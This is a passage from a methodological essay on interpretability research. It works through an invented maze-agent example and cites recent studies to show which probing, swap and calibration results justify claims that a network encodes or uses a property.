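A claim that a property is absent needs only steps 1 to 5, because it rests on collisions, and no number of failed decoders can replace them. A claim that the property is accessible needs steps 1 to 7, and a claim that the network uses it needs all ten.

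A detector doesn't need steps 8 to 10, but it does need to detect its intended event accurately under the shifts it will meet. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) put wrong intermediate results into multi-step arithmetic problems. Their probes detected the corrupted context with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants, and they still worked when whole problems were held out from training. But the same probes were near chance at predicting which corrupted problems would end in a wrong answer, so they would be useless for detecting failure.

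The threshold needs testing as well as the ranking. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that its probes' probabilities were much less accurate on some datasets than on others, and particularly poor on one about mental health. A threshold that gives few false alarms on one kind of conversation may therefore miss most of the cases in another.

### Is the door locked?

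The numbers in this example are invented. An agent moves through mazes. At each step, a compressor turns what the agent sees into a vector of 32 numbers, and the agent chooses its move from that vector alone. At a junction, it can take a short corridor with a door or a longer one that is always open. The door is on the left in half the mazes.

The claim is that the vector encodes whether the door is locked and that the agent's turn depends on this information. If you replace "locked" with "unlocked", the agent should turn towards the door, and the opposite replacement should make it turn away. Replacing "locked" with "locked" should change nothing. The claim fails if the replacements are no better than random edits at producing the predicted turns.

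**Collisions.** The researcher builds 1,000 pairs of mazes that differ only in the lock. In 300 pairs, both mazes give exactly the same vector, so any decoder must get at least one maze in each of those pairs wrong, and its accuracy can't exceed 1 − 300/2,000 = 85%. If the vector alone determines the agent's move, the agent must turn the same way in both mazes of a colliding pair. The researcher runs the agent on those pairs to check this. Any difference would show that the lock affects the decision by a route that bypasses the vector.

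**Decoders.** A linear probe, trained on other mazes, scores 62% on these pairs, and a small neural network scores 84%. Every decoder gets exactly one maze right in each colliding pair, so each gets 300 of those 600 mazes right. The small network's 84% is 1,680 correct answers, and subtracting those 300 leaves 1,380. It therefore decodes the lock almost perfectly in the other 1,400 mazes, where the paired vectors differ, with 98.6% correct. The linear probe does poorly on the same mazes, with 940 correct, or 67%.

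The control task assigns a random label to each combination of maze layout and lock state. The same layouts appear in the training and test sets, with different starting points. The small network scores 51% on these labels, so its 84% doesn't come from memorising layouts.

Linear erasure doesn't change the agent's turns, but the small network can still read the lock afterwards, so the result doesn't show whether the agent uses this information. The researcher moves on to replacement.

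For the replacement test, the researcher uses separate pairs of mazes to run an alignment search for a four-dimensional subspace that carries the lock. The encoding within this linear subspace can be nonlinear. The researcher then takes 200 new pairs that don't collide and copies these four coordinates from one maze to the other. This changes the turn as predicted in 156 pairs (78%). Copying random four-dimensional subspaces, with edits scaled to the same size, does so in 6 (3%).

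For a proportion $p$ of $n$ independent pairs, Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval that also works near 0 and 100%:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

That is about 72 to 83% for the lock and 1 to 6% for random directions.

In 30% of the matched pairs, the vector doesn't encode the lock. In the other 70%, it encodes the lock in a form that a small network can decode but a linear probe mostly can't. When the researcher replaces the lock, the agent's turn changes as predicted in about 78% of those pairs, or about 55% of all the matched pairs. Ordinary mazes may have a very different share of collisions.

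The swap failed in 44 of the 200 pairs. The four dimensions may miss part of the encoding, or the agent may sometimes ignore the lock. To find out, you can count the pairs in which the unedited agent turns differently in the two mazes. If there are only 160 such pairs, the 156 successes are close to the most that any swap could achieve.

### The vector might store the plan instead

One rival explanation fits all of these numbers. The vector might store the agent's intended turn and the door's side, but not whether the door is locked. A locked door on the left and an unlocked door on the right both lead the agent to turn right. To recover whether the door is locked, a decoder must combine the intended turn and the door's side with an exclusive or, which a small network can compute but a linear probe can't. Swapping the intended turn within a matched pair would also change the route as predicted.

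A linear probe for the intended turn is an easy first check, but a better test uses a source maze whose door is on the opposite side from the base maze's. Suppose the base maze has an unlocked door on the left and the source maze has a locked door on the right, so the agent intends to turn left in both. If the swap copies the lock, the agent should avoid the door in the base maze and turn right, but if it copies the intention, the agent should still turn left. Turning left would change the verdict to "the vector contains the intended turn, and the lock can be worked out from it".

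### Change one number at a time

Each row changes one result and keeps the others.

| Changed result | How the verdict moves |
|---|---|
| No pairs collide | The ceiling rises to 100%, so nothing shows that the lock is absent anywhere. The network's 84% now leaves a gap that a better decoder might close. |
| 400 pairs collide | The ceiling is 80%, which the network's 84% contradicts. The tolerance must be too loose, because a decoder is telling some "colliding" pairs apart. |
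| The linear probe scores 84% | The lock is linearly accessible wherever the vector carries it, and linear erasure becomes a useful test. |
| The small network scores 62% | Neither decoder reads the lock well, but the swap still shows that the turn depends on something that differs with it. |
| The small network scores 83% on the control task | Its 84% on the lock is weak evidence. The evidence of use stands, because the search for the subspace didn't rely on that probe. |
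| The swap works in 10 pairs (5%, about 3 to 9%) | The lock is readable, but there is no good evidence that the agent uses it. |
| Random directions work in 150 pairs (75%) | Almost any edit of this size changes the turn, so use is undetermined. |

### What each pattern permits

| Pattern of results | Permitted claim |
|---|---|
| The network can't do the task, or the procedure misses a planted variable of realistic strength | Undetermined, whatever the other scores |
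| Many matched pairs collide | This representation doesn't distinguish the property in those pairs; another place might |
| Few pairs collide and no decoder beats the baselines | These decoders didn't recover the property; whether others could is undetermined |
| A decoder beats the baselines and its own control score | The property is accessible to that class of decoder; use is undetermined |
| Accuracy holds under every shift the researcher expects | The probe works as a detector under those shifts |
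| A swap gives the predicted output far more often than any control | On inputs like these, the output depends on what the swap replaced |
| The same, but no decoder reads the property | The same, though the swap may have replaced a related signal |
| A swap does little, although a similar edit of a property known to be used works | Swapping this subspace rarely changes this output; the interval gives an upper limit |
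| A swap does little, and no edit at this place has ever worked | Use is undetermined |
| A swap and one of its controls work about equally well | Use is undetermined |

Researchers can commit to such a table in advance. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of how language models turn written theories into code, fixed beforehand which sentences it could use to report each outcome. It also had to establish that a run was valid before asking whether the results supported the hypothesis. Both rules are easy to apply to probing, where researchers may be tempted to soften a verdict of "undetermined" after seeing the results.

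### Published protocols

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) describe the closest published protocol in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They study language models that write out their reasoning before answering. A probe that seems to detect the final answer early may only be detecting the word the model is about to write. They therefore train two probes at the same token, one for the next candidate answer the text will mention and one for the final answer.

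On a synthetic puzzle, they probed Qwen3.5-4B just before it first named a wrong candidate. The probe for the next candidate mentioned scored 96.6% (chance was 23.4%), and the probe for the final answer scored 22.1% (chance was 18.6%). When they planted the correct candidate in the activations at a tenth of full strength, the second probe scored 31.7%, so it could detect a signal of that strength. It could still have missed a weaker signal or one in another form.

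Han and colleagues first tried to steer the model along the probe's direction. A preliminary check should have changed the final answer but did so in none of 400 cases. They declared the method uninterpretable and drew no conclusion about use, consistent with the table above. They then copied whole activation vectors from the position just before one mention to the position just before another. The model produced the copied candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the vector came from a random position, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%. They call this result exploratory because they designed the experiment after the first one failed, and they note that a vector just before a word must carry whatever produces that word.

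In a separate test of Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, the reverse was true, and the final answer was much easier to read than the next option mentioned. This test used a different model, task, positions and probe, so nobody knows which of these differences mattered. That is a good reason to name the network and the inputs in the claim.

Random directions may be too weak a control. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) adds a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert chose a particular wrong option. This makes three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The paper then tests whether the models use this cue again when they explain their answers. In the strongest case, a probe's direction predicted the cue with an $R^2$ of 0.95, and edits along it had a larger effect than edits along a random direction in all three seeds. But a direction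 fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76% of that effect.

In the maze, suppose a subspace fitted to shuffled locks gave the predicted turn in 110 of the 200 pairs. Only 46 of the 156 successes would then be specific to the lock, a difference of 23 percentage points instead of 75. This control takes one more search and is worth running whenever the real subspace is fitted.

Eftekharizadeh also forbids choosing where to intervene based on the intervention's effect. This prevents cherry-picking, but it can miss places that matter, such as the poorly decodable middle-layer tokens in the vision transformer that counts shapes. Choosing by effect and then testing on new pairs also protects against cherry-picking and misses fewer of these places.

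A failed edit can also mean that the edit was too weak. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied cases where a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign in otherwise correct mathematics. Their results met 23 of the 29 pass criteria they had fixed before scoring new data. Subtracting one direction from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B flipped 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in integration by parts. The same edit flipped almost no signs in Phi-4, although Phi-4 also settles on the sign in its late layers. Phi-4 writes the sign redundantly across about 15 layers and gives it a much larger margin over the opposite sign. The failed edit therefore doesn't show that those layers have no effect on the sign.

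A report on an edit should count the correct answers it breaks as well as the errors it fixes. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, asked Pythia-1.4B to recall which word a prompt had paired with another. At a checkpoint partway through training, steering the model towards the word a probe had decoded fixed 56 of 298 errors, compared with 12 for a random direction. But accuracy over all 400 questions fell from 25.5% to 23.8%, which implies that steering broke about 63 of the 102 answers that had been right. Steering towards the true answer fixed 239 errors, so the method worked with the right target, and much of the problem was the target the probe chose.

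Barez and colleagues list six standards for what a study should report: control tasks, simple probes unless a complex one is justified, causal tests, trends across layers as well as the best layer, a clear distinction between encoding and use, and stability across seeds and data splits. In the maze, a researcher who followed their preference for simple probes would have thought the lock was mostly unreadable, unless the gap between 62% and the 85% ceiling led them to try a larger probe. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) counts a property as encoded only if the probe's answer reverses when a minimal edit to the input reverses the property. This test is stricter than average accuracy, and matched pairs make it easy to run.

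Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to list the assumptions behind every causal claim about a network's internals, say how they tested them, and explain how the conclusion would change if those assumptions were false. For the maze, one assumption is that the agent reads nothing except the vector. They report that none of 30 papers had a section devoted to such assumptions. But the people who coded those papers read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show what the main text contains. A smaller audit searched the main text of ten hand-picked papers and also found no such section, though the recommendation doesn't depend on either count.

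### Pairs, seeds and places

For a large effect, 200 pairs are plenty. With 16 successes in 20 pairs, the interval would run from about 58 to 92%, still far above the random control. Agarwal and colleagues' 13 successes out of 14 give an interval of about 69 to 99%, which is enough to show that the edit works but too wide to tell whether its success rate differs from another model's 80%.

Showing that an effect is small takes many more pairs. Suppose the researcher would ignore any effect below 5%. With 6 successes in 200 pairs, the interval still reaches 6%. With 30 in 1,000, the same 3% rate, it stops at about 4%. This calculation is worth doing before collecting data. Sion estimated that a final test with about 600 groups of mazes would have had only a 35% chance of detecting an advantage of two percentage points, so he didn't run it.

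Whether a result passes a significance threshold also depends on sample size. In Han and colleagues' main test, the final answer was readable at 3.5 points above chance, which fell short of their threshold with 353 examples. In a larger set of 883, 4.5 points above chance passed. The verdict changed from "separated" to "both readable" although the two effects are almost the same size. Reporting the effect and its interval avoids this problem.

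These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. If the 200 pairs came from 20 layouts, with ten pairs each, and results within a layout had a correlation of 0.3, the sample would carry about as much information as 54 independent pairs. The interval for the swap would widen to about 65–87%.

A chance level of 25% can be too low when a decoder must get both mazes in a pair right. A decoder that always gives the two mazes opposite answers, without knowing which is which, succeeds half the time. When Sion simulated such a decoder, testing against 25% indicated a signal every time. He switched to scoring single inputs against 50% and treated each group of related mazes as one unit in the significance test.

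Retraining a probe with different seeds shows whether its score is stable. In Han and colleagues' larger set, the verdict changed from "separated" with one seed to "both readable" with the median of three. But three probes of one agent don't show what other agents do, so a claim about agents trained in a certain way needs several trained agents, even if the budget then covers fewer pairs per agent.

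When you test many places, the best one can look successful by chance. A language model with 32 layers and four plausible tokens has 128 places to try. Suppose none of them carries the property and any edit gives the predicted output 3% of the time. If you test each place on 50 pairs, and the results are independent, the best place will score 10% or more nearly nine times out of ten. On new pairs it will score about 3%. Selecting the best place takes 6,400 edited runs, and testing that place and one random control on 200 new pairs takes another 400.

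Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded an older plot from their evidence because its layer had been chosen by test accuracy. A study that reports several places instead of only the best one can correct for the number of tests. With 128 places and an overall error rate of 5%, a result at any one place would need p < 0.0004 to count as significant.

### Calibrate the protocol on known mechanisms

The maze agent's true mechanism is unknown, so the example can't show how often the protocol gives a wrong verdict. Researchers can measure this error rate on networks whose mechanisms they know.

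For the maze, this means training three extra agents. The first has a compressor that receives no information about the lock, so the property is absent and the protocol should find collisions. The second can see the lock but carries a key that opens every door, so it has no reason to use that information and the swap should have no effect. The third has a mechanism, built in by the researcher, that represents the lock in a known form and uses it to determine the turn.

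Runs with shuffled labels and with a planted signal take so little compute that every study can include them. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for finding patterns in genetic sequences, includes both in every analysis. It plants the signal by simulating labels from five known features.

Transformers with built-in mechanisms also exist. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to make them. One is to compile a simple program directly into a network's weights, and the other is to train a network so that interventions affect it as they affect the program. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 programs with their compiled transformers. *InterpBench* (2024) uses the training method. It began with 86 transformers and later added 69 more.

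A calibration should include properties that the network computes but doesn't use for the output in question. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the protocol classifies 3 of 60 unused properties as used. Its false-positive rate is then 5%, with an interval of about 2 to 14%. Running it on 60 used properties gives its miss rate. A researcher who loosens a threshold to detect more of the used properties can then see how many unused ones are also classified as used.

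These rates may not carry over to ordinary networks, since findings on compiled transformers may not hold for naturally trained ones (*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, 2024). Compiled networks are unusually tidy, so a protocol that fails on them is unlikely to work elsewhere, and even a successful one still needs testing on harder cases. Small trained networks with a well-understood mechanism, such as the recurrent networks with onion representations, are a useful next step.
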